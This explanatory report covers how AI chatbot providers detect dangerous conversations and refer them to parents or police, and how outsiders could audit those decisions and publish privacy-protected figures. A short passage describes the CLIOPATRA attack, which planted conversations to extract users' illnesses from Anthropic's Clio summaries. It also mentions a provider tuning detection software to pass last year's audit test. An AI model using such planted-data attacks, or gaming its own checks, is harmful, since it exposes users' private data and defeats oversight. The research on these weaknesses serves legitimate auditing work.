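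The institute's wider testing, which ran for weeks, did produce four alerts. Before OpenAI launched its new teen mode in August 2026, testers sent 990 prompts from one account and received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from another account and received two alerts, each within an hour of testing on that topic. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on a history of worrying chats than on how serious a single message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework may not trigger an alert when they first mention suicide.

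OpenAI disputed the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). It told the institute that alerts do not start working until about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer, and the institute stood by its interpretation.

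The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how many accounts were past the three-hour mark. Suppose there were 12, each with a 50% chance of producing an alert. All 12 would fail to produce one only about once in 4,000 tests. If there were only four, all of them would fail once in 16 tests, which could easily be bad luck. Either way, the test was useful, because OpenAI then added the three-hour delay to its help page, where parents can read about it.

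Two alerts for 450 prompts is not a detection rate. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a helpline number, but the threshold for alerting a parent is higher. All 450 prompts also came from one account, and a parent would not need a separate alert for each concerning prompt. The three-day delay is better evidence of a problem, since OpenAI aims to send alerts within an hour.

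Even this test couldn't show which step had failed. The software may have missed the messages, or a reviewer may have read them and decided no alert was needed, perhaps because the chats looked staged. Only OpenAI's records show which happened, and so whether it would have to fix the software or its instructions to reviewers.

Providers can also learn of danger from user reports, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested how OpenAI handles them. In September 2025, CCDH researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's form for EU users to report 20 harmful answers about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI replied to one report after a week and to none of the others within two weeks, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The reply didn't say which report it was about. The test measured how OpenAI treats people who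 report a problem. It doesn't show how many dangers OpenAI overlooked, because the company may have acted on some of the reports without replying.

### An invented example with a billion conversations

The following example, which uses invented numbers and rounded totals, shows why missed cases are so hard to count. Suppose a provider handles 1 billion conversations, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Its software flags 90% of the dangerous conversations and 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers then refer half of the flagged dangerous conversations to police, along with 0.02% of the flagged harmless ones.

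| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Flagged by software | 900 | 1 million |
| Referred to police | 450 | 200 |
| Flagged, then dismissed by reviewers | 450 | 999,800 |
| Never flagged | 100 | 999 million |

The provider makes 650 referrals, of which 200, or 31%, are mistaken. It also misses 550 dangerous cases, 100 because the software never flagged them and 450 because reviewers dismissed them. If the provider publishes only the total of 650 referrals, readers can't tell how many were mistaken or how many dangerous cases it missed.

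Harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one, so even with an error rate of 0.1%, reviewers see about 1,100 harmless flags for each dangerous one. Almost all the flagged conversations turn out to be fiction, jokes or anger.

The reviewers' accuracy across all flags would also look impressive, at 99.94%, even though they dismiss half of the dangerous cases. A reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 99.91% of the time. A provider could truthfully advertise either figure, so readers need separate error rates for dangerous and harmless cases.

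In this example, better reviewing would help more than making the software more sensitive, because most of the missed cases had already reached a reviewer. Suppose the software now flagged 95% of dangerous conversations but also 0.2% of harmless ones. If the reviewers' rates stayed the same, they would refer 475 dangerous cases instead of 450, and 400 harmless ones instead of 200. They would also have twice as much to read.

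### Which conversations an auditor should read

Mistaken referrals are easier to audit than missed ones because there are only 650 referrals, so an auditor can read them all and compare them with whatever the police later found. Appeal overturn rates can't replace this review, since many wrongly reported users never appeal.

Missed cases are spread across a much larger group, the dismissed flags. A random sample of 10,000 dismissed flags will contain about 4.5 dangerous cases on average, but by chance it could easily contain anywhere from one to nine. Since the sample is about 1% of all dismissed flags, an auditor would estimate that reviewers had dismissed between 100 and 900 dangerous cases. That range is too wide to show whether the provider had improved since the previous year.

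Sampling the conversations that the software never flagged would be impractical. Only one in 10 million is dangerous, so an auditor would have to read about 10 million chats to find one missed case. At five minutes per chat, that would take one person more than 400 years of full-time work. This review would also expose the private conversations of millions of harmless people to a stranger.

An auditor can find more dangerous cases without reading more chats by using the risk scores that detection software typically assigns. Suppose the 10,000 dismissed flags with the highest scores contain 300 of the 450 dangerous cases. If the auditor reads 5,000 of these and 5,000 chosen at random from the other 990,000, the sample will contain about 151 dangerous cases instead of 4.5.

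The auditor has to weight the results because the sample deliberately overrepresents high-scoring flags. Each dangerous case from the high-scoring group counts as two, since the auditor read half of that group. Each dangerous case from the remaining flags counts as 198. Multiplying all 151 cases by 100, as in an ordinary random sample, would give an estimate of about 15,000 dangerous people missed by the provider.

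The estimate for low-scoring flags would still be very rough. The auditor would expect to find fewer than one dangerous case among the 5,000, and each one found would add 198 to the estimated total. But skipping low-scoring flags would be worse, because the scores come from the software under examination. An auditor who read only high-scoring flags would never find the dangers that the software consistently scores too low.

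Auditors can also misjudge which of the sampled cases are dangerous. If they were only as accurate as the original reviewers, they would recognise about two of the 4.5 dangerous cases in the simple random sample and mistake two harmless ones for dangerous, so half of the missed cases they reported would be false. In the weighted sample, they would recognise about 75 dangerous cases and still mistake only about two harmless ones for dangerous, though high-scoring harmless chats are probably harder to judge than average.

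The second review should be blind, meaning that the new reviewers don't know what the first ones decided. Reviewers who know that a colleague dismissed a case will tend to agree, and those who know that the user later killed people will tend to see warnings throughout the chat. The auditor can prevent both biases by removing the earlier decisions and mixing dismissed flags with referrals. Applied to the Tumbler Ridge chats, this method would show whether other reviewers, given the same text without the user's name, would have called the police.

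Using two blind reviewers also helps estimate how many dangerous cases both missed. Suppose each finds 75 dangerous cases in the weighted sample, and 38 of these are the same. The second reviewer found about half of the first one's cases, so each reviewer probably finds about half of all dangerous cases, and the total should be close to 150. This works only if their mistakes are independent. In practice, both will probably miss the same subtle cases, so the true total is likely to be higher.

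The best way to measure how many dangerous conversations the software misses is to plant test cases, which doesn't require reading real users' chats. The auditor writes, say, 200 dangerous conversations and feeds them into the provider's system from accounts that look ordinary. If the software flags 180 of them, it catches about 90% of such conversations, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

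A planted test case, unlike an outsider's fake threat, can be safe because the provider cooperates. The reviewer handles it like any other flag, but a hold in the system stops the referral before it leaves the company. Someone must make sure the hold works and never blocks the referral of a real threat. Some test accounts need weeks of ordinary chats, since software that looks for patterns over time may treat a brand-new account differently. Auditors should also include harmless lookalikes, such as scenes from thrillers, though 200 would be too few to measure an error rate as low as 0.02%.

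Planted cases show how well the system finds the dangers that auditors think of. Auditors could base some cases on real attackers' chats, with the details changed, but the next attacker may write completely differently. A provider could also train its software to do well on last year's test, so auditors have to write new cases for each test and keep them secret.

No method can determine exactly how many real conversations were "truly dangerous"; the example assumed that number. Some people who plan an attack lose interest, and others, like the farmer in Brazil, are arrested before anyone can know what they would have done. An audit can measure how often a provider's decisions match those of careful reviewers with more time, which is still far more than the public knows today.

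### Audits and data access in the EU

The yearly audit that OpenAI will have to commission for ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act could give outsiders some of this access. OpenAI must assess risks including those to minors, public security and users' mental well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

No other AI chatbot had this status when the Commission announced the decision, so Anthropic, for example, doesn't have to commission the same audit for Claude. Even for ChatGPT, the scope of the audit is uncertain, because the designation is based on the search function. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the Commission similarly designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service.

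There are good arguments for including the chats. The DSA requires companies to assess risks from their service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may qualify as one. It would be odd to assess ChatGPT's effect on users' mental health and leave out the conversations in which people discuss suicide. But OpenAI could argue for the narrower reading, and the Commission has not settled the question.

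Under the DSA, auditors check whether a company meets its general obligations, including the Article 18 duty to warn authorities about threats to life. If that article applies to ChatGPT, an auditor would have to examine how OpenAI decides when to warn the police, including cases it decided not to report. However, the company chooses and pays its auditor and can remove confidential information from the published report. The first platforms under these rules published their audits about 15 months after their duties began. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first audit would appear around spring 2028.

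The law also gives researchers who pass an official vetting process the right to request non-public data to study the risks that the DSA covers and whether a company's safeguards are adequate. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Other researchers can request only data that is publicly accessible on the service, which includes almost nothing from private chats.

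A vetted researcher probably wouldn't get access to private conversations, and shouldn't need it for most questions. They could ask for the number of flags reviewers dismissed in each language or the results of OpenAI's internal accuracy tests, neither of which needs to identify anyone.

California's Adam's Law also requires independent audits, but they concern child safety, so threats by adults would largely fall outside them.

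### Two reviews of Facebook's figures

Facebook, now part of Meta, has let outsiders review its moderation figures twice, and the two reviews examined different things.

Facebook asked a group of academics led from Yale Law School to assess whether the metrics in its enforcement reports were accurate and meaningful, and the group published the *Report of the Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group* in 2019. One metric was prevalence, the share of views that go to posts that break the rules. Facebook estimates this by having reviewers check a sample of what users see. The sample includes posts that nobody had flagged, so checking it can reveal some of what the company missed.

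The group considered Facebook's metrics reasonable but also wanted the company to publish more about how accurate its decisions were. It compared the metrics with how researchers measure crime. Police records include only reported crimes, so criminologists also survey the public to find the rest. The comparison applies well to AI chats, where a count of referrals resembles the police records. But Facebook could sample posts to measure fairly common violations, whereas planned murders are far too rare to measure with an ordinary sample of chats.

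The accounting firm EY carried out the other review, which Meta published in May 2022. EY concluded that Meta had calculated its metrics fairly by the company's own criteria and that its internal controls worked. This was stronger evidence than Meta's own assurance because EY had examined how the company produced the numbers.

If EY audited the provider in the invented example in the same way, it could confirm that the provider had made 650 referrals, counted each one once, and used the same definition all year. The provider would pass even though 200 of the referrals were mistaken and it had missed 550 dangerous cases, because the total would still be correct.

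In a review like Yale's, the reviewers might at least have objected that 650 was the wrong number to publish. A provider needs both kinds of review, and a third in which someone rereads the cases. It should also say which of these it has had, because many readers will take "audited" to mean that someone checked the decisions.

### Tamper-evident logs and cryptographic proofs

All these audits depend on the provider giving the auditor complete and accurate records. If a company faces lawsuits for failing to escalate the conversations of a user who later killed someone, it has an obvious reason to delete an embarrassing entry or add a justification afterwards.

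A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. Each time a reviewer makes a decision, the provider adds an entry and computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, from that entry and the previous fingerprint. The provider regularly publishes the latest fingerprint. If someone later alters an old entry, its fingerprint and all the later ones change and no longer match those already published. Adding random data to each entry prevents outsiders from working out its contents from the fingerprint.

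*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) explains that logs like this can also produce an "inclusion proof", a signed confirmation that a particular entry is in the log. Readers still have to trust whoever runs the log to handle the signing key properly. The paper's system uses a log run by an independent non-profit, and a log of referrals should likewise be outside the provider's control.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for a similar problem. American judges can secretly order companies to hand over people's electronic data, and the public has no good way to check whether everyone follows the rules. In the proposed system, judges, investigators and companies post cryptographic commitments to a public ledger. Each commitment binds whoever posts it to the exact contents of a document without revealing them.

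The participants can then add zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. A company could use one to show that it had followed a court order without disclosing whose data it handed over. The design also lets judges combine their records into national statistics without showing one another the individual orders.

*End-to-end verifiability* (2015) describes voting systems in which anyone can check that the published total matches the encrypted votes without learning how any person voted. An AI provider could similarly publish an encrypted record of every case its reviewers decided, the total for each outcome, and a proof that the totals match the records. Readers could then check, for example, that 650 of the recorded cases ended in a referral, without learning who the users were.

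The same methods could reveal how often staff read private chats. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) discusses "transparent decryption", in which someone can unlock encrypted data only after a public ledger has recorded the request. If reviewers needed such an entry to open a conversation, the provider couldn't secretly understate how many it had read. Users might also learn that someone had opened their conversations, so the ledger would have to delay disclosure when police were investigating a real threat.

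*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) examines software that compares users' files with known child abuse images without revealing the list of images or the files that don't match. Critics fear that a government could secretly add political images to such a list. The paper describes ways to prove that outside groups approved the list and that particular lawful images are not on it. Its system also ensures that users eventually learn about false matches.

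That last idea would also be valuable for police referrals, but the other two proofs are harder to transfer. A list of known images is fixed, and a file either matches an entry or doesn't. Threat-detection software has no list of forbidden sentences, so outside groups could approve a particular version of it but not everything it might flag.

A log also can't prove that it is complete. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) describes ways to prove that the data used in a calculation has a particular property without exposing the data, but such a proof doesn't cover data that nobody entered. If an employee phones a police officer and doesn't record the call, every mathematical check will still succeed. To help catch such omissions, police could ask for an inclusion proof with each referral. They should never ignore an urgent warning because the proof is missing, but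 they could tell the auditor afterwards that it was missing.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more ambitious check, in which a device fingerprints all the data entering and leaving a group of AI computers. Inspectors could later rerun some of the work to see whether the results match. Frequent fingerprints take up more storage, but with only one fingerprint a month, inspectors would have to rerun the whole month's work. In principle this could expose a provider that had removed a damaging conversation from its records, but it couldn't detect an escalation made by phone, because the call never passes through those computers.

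Even a complete log with flawless proofs can't show that the decisions it records, by people and software, were right. Amazon's million mistaken reports would have passed every such check, because Amazon did find the matches and send the reports.

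## Publishing detailed figures without exposing users

An auditor can read users' chats under strict controls, but everyone else must rely on published figures. Those figures can also expose someone, which gives providers a reason to publish only totals. Government statisticians face the same problem with data on crime and illness. Their methods would let a provider publish far more than OpenAI does now, though not every breakdown that outsiders might want.

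### How a count can identify someone

Suppose OpenAI divided 200 police referrals among 40 countries, two age groups and four types of harm. The table would have 320 cells, with an average of 0.6 referrals per cell. If the referrals fell into the cells at random, about 171 cells would contain a zero, 107 a one, 33 a two and eight a higher number.

A count of one is harmless if nobody can connect it to a person. But the table might show one referral of a teenager in Iceland for a threat to a school, and a local newspaper might have reported, without giving the reason, that police searched a 16-year-old's home. Neighbours who know the house could then infer that the boy wrote to ChatGPT about attacking his school, which they couldn't have learned from the table or the article alone.

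The neighbours could also be wrong, since police may have searched the house for drugs. The UK's Government Analysis Function, which advises government statisticians, warns that falsely linking someone to a crime can cause great harm. A provider therefore has to think about people who aren't in its data.

Suspects may also recognise themselves in the figures. A man who has told only ChatGPT that he plans to kill his ex-wife could see a single referral for his country under "threat to a named person" and realise that the police know.

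The UK guidance treats counts of one and two as potentially unsafe for small areas. A count of two is a risk because either person may be able to identify the other. Zeros can also reveal information about people. If a country has six referrals for threats to relatives and zero in every other category, anyone who knows that OpenAI reported a neighbour also knows that the report was about threats to relatives.

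Under the same guidance, figures for whole countries usually count as low risk because it is hard to find one person among millions, but very sensitive subjects, such as abortion, require more protection. Police referrals surely belong in that group, and news coverage makes a single case easier to find. A count of one among all adults in Brazil is still much safer to publish than a count of one among teenagers in Iceland.

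Withholding a count of one doesn't help if readers can calculate it from other figures. If OpenAI withheld the number of Canadian teenagers but published 14 referrals for Canada, 13 of them adults, readers could work out that one was a teenager. The figures might also come from different reports. If a provider published 14 referrals for January to June and a regulator published 13 for January to May, readers could tell that there was one in June. Police counts are useful for checking a provider's figures, but they also give readers more figures to subtract.

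Percentages can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining one must show high frustration. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person. That is reasonable for frustration, but publishing a figure that reveals a single police referral needs more caution.

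### Coarser, hidden, delayed and rounded figures

The simplest remedy is to publish fewer cells. Instead of one table with 320 cells, OpenAI could publish separate tables by country, age group and type of harm, with 46 cells in total. These tables would average 5, 100 and 50 referrals per cell, respectively. Readers would see how many teenagers and how many Canadians OpenAI had reported, but not how many Canadian teenagers.

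A provider can also merge small countries into regions or add several periods together. British statisticians combine the Isles of Scilly with Cornwall in their figures on conceptions among under-18s. Merging keeps the counts exact but hides differences within each group. If OpenAI merged Canada with the United States, the figures would not show whether its promised contacts with Canadian police had changed anything.

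Small-cell suppression keeps the categories and withholds the lowest counts. The Arkansas Department of Health's *Small Numbers Standards* (2025) tell staff to withhold non-zero counts below ten, with some exceptions, and then as many other cells as needed to keep readers from working out the withheld counts by subtraction. The second step can remove a lot more data, as this invented table shows.

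| Referrals | Threat to a named person | Threat to a place or group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| Country B | 31 | 14 | 45 |
| Country C | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 73 | 29 | 102 |

Only the 3 is below ten, but readers could work it out by subtracting 24 from 27, so the provider has to withhold the 24 as well. Readers could still recover both figures from the column totals, so the provider also has to withhold one more cell in each column, such as the 18 and the 12. With four of the six cells withheld, readers can work out only that the 3 lies between 0 and 15.

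If the referrals were spread evenly across the 320-cell table, a threshold of ten would probably remove every non-zero count. In practice, a few large countries probably account for most referrals, so the table would keep some of their counts and lose those of the smaller countries.

A fixed threshold for withholding small counts can also protect the company more than its users. Suppose executives overruled three recommendations to call the police in a year. Publishing that worldwide count would identify no one, because the users involved could be any of hundreds of millions of people, but a strict threshold would let the company withhold it. The threshold should depend on both the size of the count and the number of people it could refer to.

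Delaying publication mainly protects police investigations, because a suspect can't learn about a recent referral from a table published a year later. But old news stories stay online, so a delay does little to protect a teenager in Iceland whose case was in the news. It also postpones criticism of bad policies. A provider could publish worldwide totals promptly and delay only the country tables.

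Rounding gives every cell a number. If OpenAI rounded to the nearest five, the 14 Canadian referrals and the 13 adults would both become 15, and subtracting them would give zero. But columns may no longer add up, and ones and twos become zeros. New Zealand limits the distortion by rounding its census counts to multiples of three.

The Government Analysis Function also warns that rounding fails if several events concern the same person. If a provider sent police 17 reports about one user, rounding 17 to 15 wouldn't protect that user.

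### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces these rules of thumb with a mathematical guarantee. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes an extra record. A randomised method M of publishing figures is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the results, and a smaller value means more privacy. When ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so no result can be more than 2.72 times as likely with a person's case in the data as without it. If a neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI reported the man next door, the published figures could justify raising that to 23% at most.

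*PriPeARL* (2018), a paper on LinkedIn's system for reporting statistics, describes the usual method for counts. LinkedIn adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The distribution's scale is b = Δ/ε, where Δ, the sensitivity, is the most that one record can change the count.

If each person has only one case, Δ is 1. The probability density of the noise at z is (1/2b)e^(−|z|/b). Adding one case moves the curve by 1, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/b). Since b is 1/ε, that maximum is e^ε, as the definition requires.

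The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × b, or about 1.4 when ε is 1. Noise of this size barely affects a count of 200 but makes a count of 3 unreliable.

| | One table, ε = 1 | Five tables, ε = 0.2 each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| 95% range for a true count of 200 | 197 to 203 | 185 to 215 |
| 95% range for a true count of 3 | 0 to 6 | −12 to 18 |

The second column is worse because the same person appears in all five tables, for example once by country and once by age, and the privacy losses add up. To keep the total ε at 1, the provider can use an ε of only 0.2 for each table, which makes the noise five times as large.

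The budget doesn't have to be split among the cells of a table, because each person appears in only one of them. A table of 40 countries therefore needs no more noise per cell than a single total. The 320-cell table would still be useless, since the noise in each cell would have a standard deviation of 1.4, more than twice the average count of 0.6. Adding up all 320 noisy cells would give a total with a standard deviation of about 25.

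A provider can make its method of adding noise public, unlike secret edits to a table. *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (2020) explains that a company can describe its noise in full without weakening the privacy guarantee. Readers can then judge whether noise explains a discrepancy. If a provider reported 200 referrals with noise of 1.4 and police had received 240, the difference would have to come from something else. An auditor would still need to confirm that the provider drew the noise only once, rather than redrawing it until it liked the result.

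Noise added to the figures does not protect users if police publish an exact count of the same cases. It can also hide unfair treatment. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that noise affects small groups more and can create or amplify bias. For example, if four of a provider's 12 referrals of Portuguese speakers were mistakes, noisy figures might make that group look no worse off than any other.

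### Summaries that nobody has to read chats to write

Counts can't show what people discuss with a chatbot. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic introduced that year to study millions of conversations without human readers. Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another automated check removes descriptions that still contain private information.

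Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final output from 5,000 conversations. But they relied on several imperfect safeguards instead of a formal guarantee, which they considered difficult to apply to detailed text.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers, describes a system meant to provide a formal privacy guarantee. The system groups conversations with a differentially private method, then adds noise to each group's size and to counts of keywords from a fixed list. A language model writes the summary from the most common keywords. Because the model works only from this protected data and never sees the chats, nothing it writes can weaken the guarantee.

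As the researchers tightened privacy, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300, and a score for how well the system covered the topics in ordinary summaries fell from 0.72 to 0.08. Even the tightest setting had a total ε of about 5, which allows a result to be roughly 150 times as likely with a given conversation as without it. The guarantee also covers one conversation, not one user, so it would be weaker for someone who wrote to ChatGPT repeatedly, like the Brazilian farmer.

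*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested how easily the less formal systems leak by planting fake email addresses, phone numbers and similar text in 3,000 invented conversations. When summaries of grouped conversations quoted examples, they leaked planted text from 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per group and deleting recognisable identifiers stopped the leaks, but reduced the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The filter looked for patterns like the planted ones, so it might well miss a description such as "the only dentist in the village".

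In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting their own conversations. Their targets were invented medical chats, and the attacker already knew each person's age, gender and five symptoms. Using Claude models, they recovered the illness from 26% of the targets when Clio analysed about 1,000 other chats, and from 2% when it analysed 100,000. Whenever the attack produced an answer, it was right. Across all the models they tested, Clio's automated privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries that leaked an illness.

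Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, considers such an attack possible but impractical. The attacker wouldn't know the research question or the dates in advance, and the planted chats would have to survive random sampling and human review. The company also had a team at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from published summaries, and the team failed. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit didn't test planted chats, and that a researcher, or someone who knows one, might know a study's details beforehand. The audit is good evidence that outsiders can't identify people from the published data alone, but not that an attack using planted chats would fail.

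Rare, dangerous chats are the hardest to summarise safely. The target, place and date that make a threat credible would also identify the person who wrote it. Without these details, a summary might reveal only that a user wanted to hurt someone, which is too vague for readers to judge a provider's threshold for escalation. Publishing only categories with a minimum number of chats would leave out most unusual threats altogether.

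Differential privacy makes this conflict unavoidable, because a system that reliably reported a plot discussed in only one conversation would break the privacy guarantee. For example, if ε is 1 and a system mentions a plot to bomb a station 1% of the time when nobody has discussed one, it can mention such a plot at most 2.7% of the time when one person has discussed it in one conversation.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. These changes make Clio better at finding dangerous users, but Anthropic couldn't safely publish the results.

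### Does privacy rule out detail?

Privacy is a good reason to withhold the 320-cell table, but not a worldwide breakdown of the same 200 referrals into four types of harm, which would average 50 per type. Earlier stages involve far more people, so providers could publish finer breakdowns of flags and reviewed cases.

Companies already publish some very small counts. Automattic's Tumblr report attributed eight government requests to seven countries outside the United States, so six of those countries must have made exactly one each. A count of requests by country doesn't necessarily reveal where the user lives or what police suspect, so it is safer to publish than a count of referrals broken down by age and harm. The Tumblr report still shows that a company can publish a count of one when readers can't use it to identify a person.

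Privacy methods can allow organizations to publish more detail. The Wikimedia Foundation had long published daily page views for each Wikipedia article, but editors and researchers also wanted them by country. *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees* (Adeleye, Berghel and colleagues, 2023) describes how the foundation began releasing those figures in June 2023, using differential privacy. The approach benefits from Wikipedia's enormous counts, so it would suit a provider's flags much better than its referrals, which are rarer.

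### What the public, researchers and auditors should see

Providers can usually publish worldwide totals and breakdowns by one characteristic at a time. They can also publish figures for countries where the counts are large enough, and combine the rest. They can include short descriptions of individual cases if they leave out the country, date and unusual details. Automattic's account of the user who idolised the Columbine shooters is a good model. OpenAI has promised anonymised examples in its Community Safety Report, which would be more informative if an auditor picked the cases at random.

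Vetted researchers could see breakdowns that would reveal too much if published, such as mistaken referrals by language and type of threat. Anthropic has tried a limited form of research access. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The groups wrote their own questions and received only grouped results. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse risks, confidential information and accuracy, but otherwise had no say over the findings.

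The pilot was slow and expensive. Researchers couldn't read the chats, so they had trouble spotting when Claude had misunderstood a question. Anthropic also warns that the summaries sometimes overstate safety problems, which would matter a lot in a study of whether reviewers mistake thriller writing for real threats. It removed or edited less than 5% of the groups in each study, mostly to avoid revealing how users had got around its safeguards, but a study of missed dangers might need those groups.

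Researchers could instead send questions to a system that automatically adds noise to the answers, as *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) recommends. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) proposes giving each researcher a privacy budget, so that company staff wouldn't have to approve every question. This would give the company less chance to block awkward questions. But researchers who pooled their answers would also pool their budgets, so the system needs an overall limit as well.

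*The Accountability Paradox* also points out that differential privacy is unsuitable for studying individual moderation decisions. Only an auditor should see the material needed to study them, including the chats, the reviewers' reasons, users' identities and what police later found. The auditor should also see the exact figures behind every withheld or noisy cell, to check that the provider applied its own rules.

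### When records for auditors become surveillance

Auditors can reread a dismissed flag only if the provider keeps the conversation. In the earlier invented example, reviewers dismissed about a million flags, all but 450 harmless. Keeping all those conversations would create an archive of people's fantasies, jokes and worst moments, selected because software flagged them. Police could demand it with a warrant, hackers could steal it, and the provider might be tempted to use it to rate its users. Adding noise to the published figures, as differential privacy does, wouldn't protect the archive. NIST notes that the technique doesn't necessarily protect stored data.

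Checking for bias can require even more information. To compare errors by ethnicity, a provider would have to record or guess each user's ethnicity. Comparing them by the language of the chat is less precise, but the provider already has that information.

A provider could limit the archive by keeping a random 1% of dismissed flags, plus a larger share of those with high risk scores. It could store these flags separately, encrypted with a key that only the auditor holds, ban their use against users and delete them on a fixed date.

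A sample is much less useful for investigating a particular decision, because the relevant chat probably won't be in it. The Tumbler Ridge shooting came about eight months after OpenAI flagged the killer's account, so deleting everything after six months would have destroyed the evidence. Companies should therefore keep the few cases that staff seriously consider referring to police for longer, perhaps two years, even when staff decide against it. This means companies will keep some harmless people's most alarming conversations in case an auditor needs them.

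## A set of metrics for escalation reports

Complete records are of little use to the public unless the provider counts the right things in them. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, describes the criteria, volumes and error rates of police referrals as "almost entirely outside public view". Several groups have proposed figures that AI companies should publish, and an escalation report can use many of them. But most of the proposals don't cover police referrals themselves, so the remaining metrics have to be based on what went wrong in cases such as Tumbler Ridge.

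### What earlier proposals include

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies developing large AI models publish regular reports in a common format, with contents drawn from the 100 questions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Each report would include how often users break the company's usage policy, how accurately the company detects violations, and whether it tells users about its enforcement decisions and lets them appeal.

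The format borrows from social media companies' reports, which put their figures in one place, under set headings, with some explanation. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted to fix three weaknesses of those reports: companies choose their own figures, present them in different ways, and often don't explain how they calculated them. In the researchers' design, someone other than the company decides which figures to list. If the company withholds a figure, it keeps the field in the report and, where possible, explains why.

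For police referrals, even an empty field would be progress, since most social media reports don't mention them at all.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the paper, had already made a similar proposal in *Generative AI Companies Must Publish Transparency Reports*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Companies would define each type of harmful output, explain how they detect it, and report how often it occurs and how well enforcement works. This proposal covers only what chatbots produce, so if a user describes a planned murder and the chatbot refuses to help, there may be no harmful output to count.

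Civil-society groups have demanded metrics that relate more closely to escalation. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026), written for the research institute Data & Society, says states should make companies report how many crisis triggers they detect, their false positives and negatives, and the "time to handoff". A handoff here means moving the user to a crisis line, a professional or other human support. Oduro doesn't mention police referrals, but the same measures would work for them.

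*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law drafted for three advocacy groups, would require providers to publish safety information every month and let a state's attorney general decide what it had to include. Monthly figures would suit flags better than referrals, because flags are more numerous. A provider that makes 240 referrals in half a year averages 40 a month, so most countries in a monthly breakdown would have only one or two.

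The bill is also unclear about referrals. According to its list of highlights, it would prevent companies from giving police access to chats without a warrant, but the relevant clause only stops governments from compelling access. Under that clause, a company could still voluntarily give police a chat, and the public would need to know how often this happened.

### Which facts lead to a referral

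A count of referrals means little unless readers know what qualifies as a referral. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026) looks for these criteria in 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. No company disclosed which specific facts decide a referral, and none said it would tell users afterwards.

OpenAI did best. It was the only company that limited referrals to imminent risks, and the only one that said people decide whether to refer a case. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure over serious harm to any person or to property, and describes the required certainty only as a good-faith belief. Google and xAI have general information-sharing clauses that don't name the police as a recipient.

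But OpenAI's result depends on which of its documents takes priority. Its safety notice of April 2026 covers imminent and credible threats to others. Its privacy policy of September 2026 still lets it share data with governments to protect its own rights and property. Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the safety notice. If the privacy policy takes priority instead, none of the six companies has narrowed its referrals to threats to life or safety. Three authors judged the documents independently and agreed on 85% of their final judgments, but their agreement can't show which document OpenAI's staff follow.

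A breakdown of OpenAI's referrals by basis could show whether its narrow notice describes what the company does. The notice would be accurate if every referral involved a threat to someone's life or safety. If, for example, 30 out of 240 concerned fraud or property damage, the notice would have misled users who relied on it.

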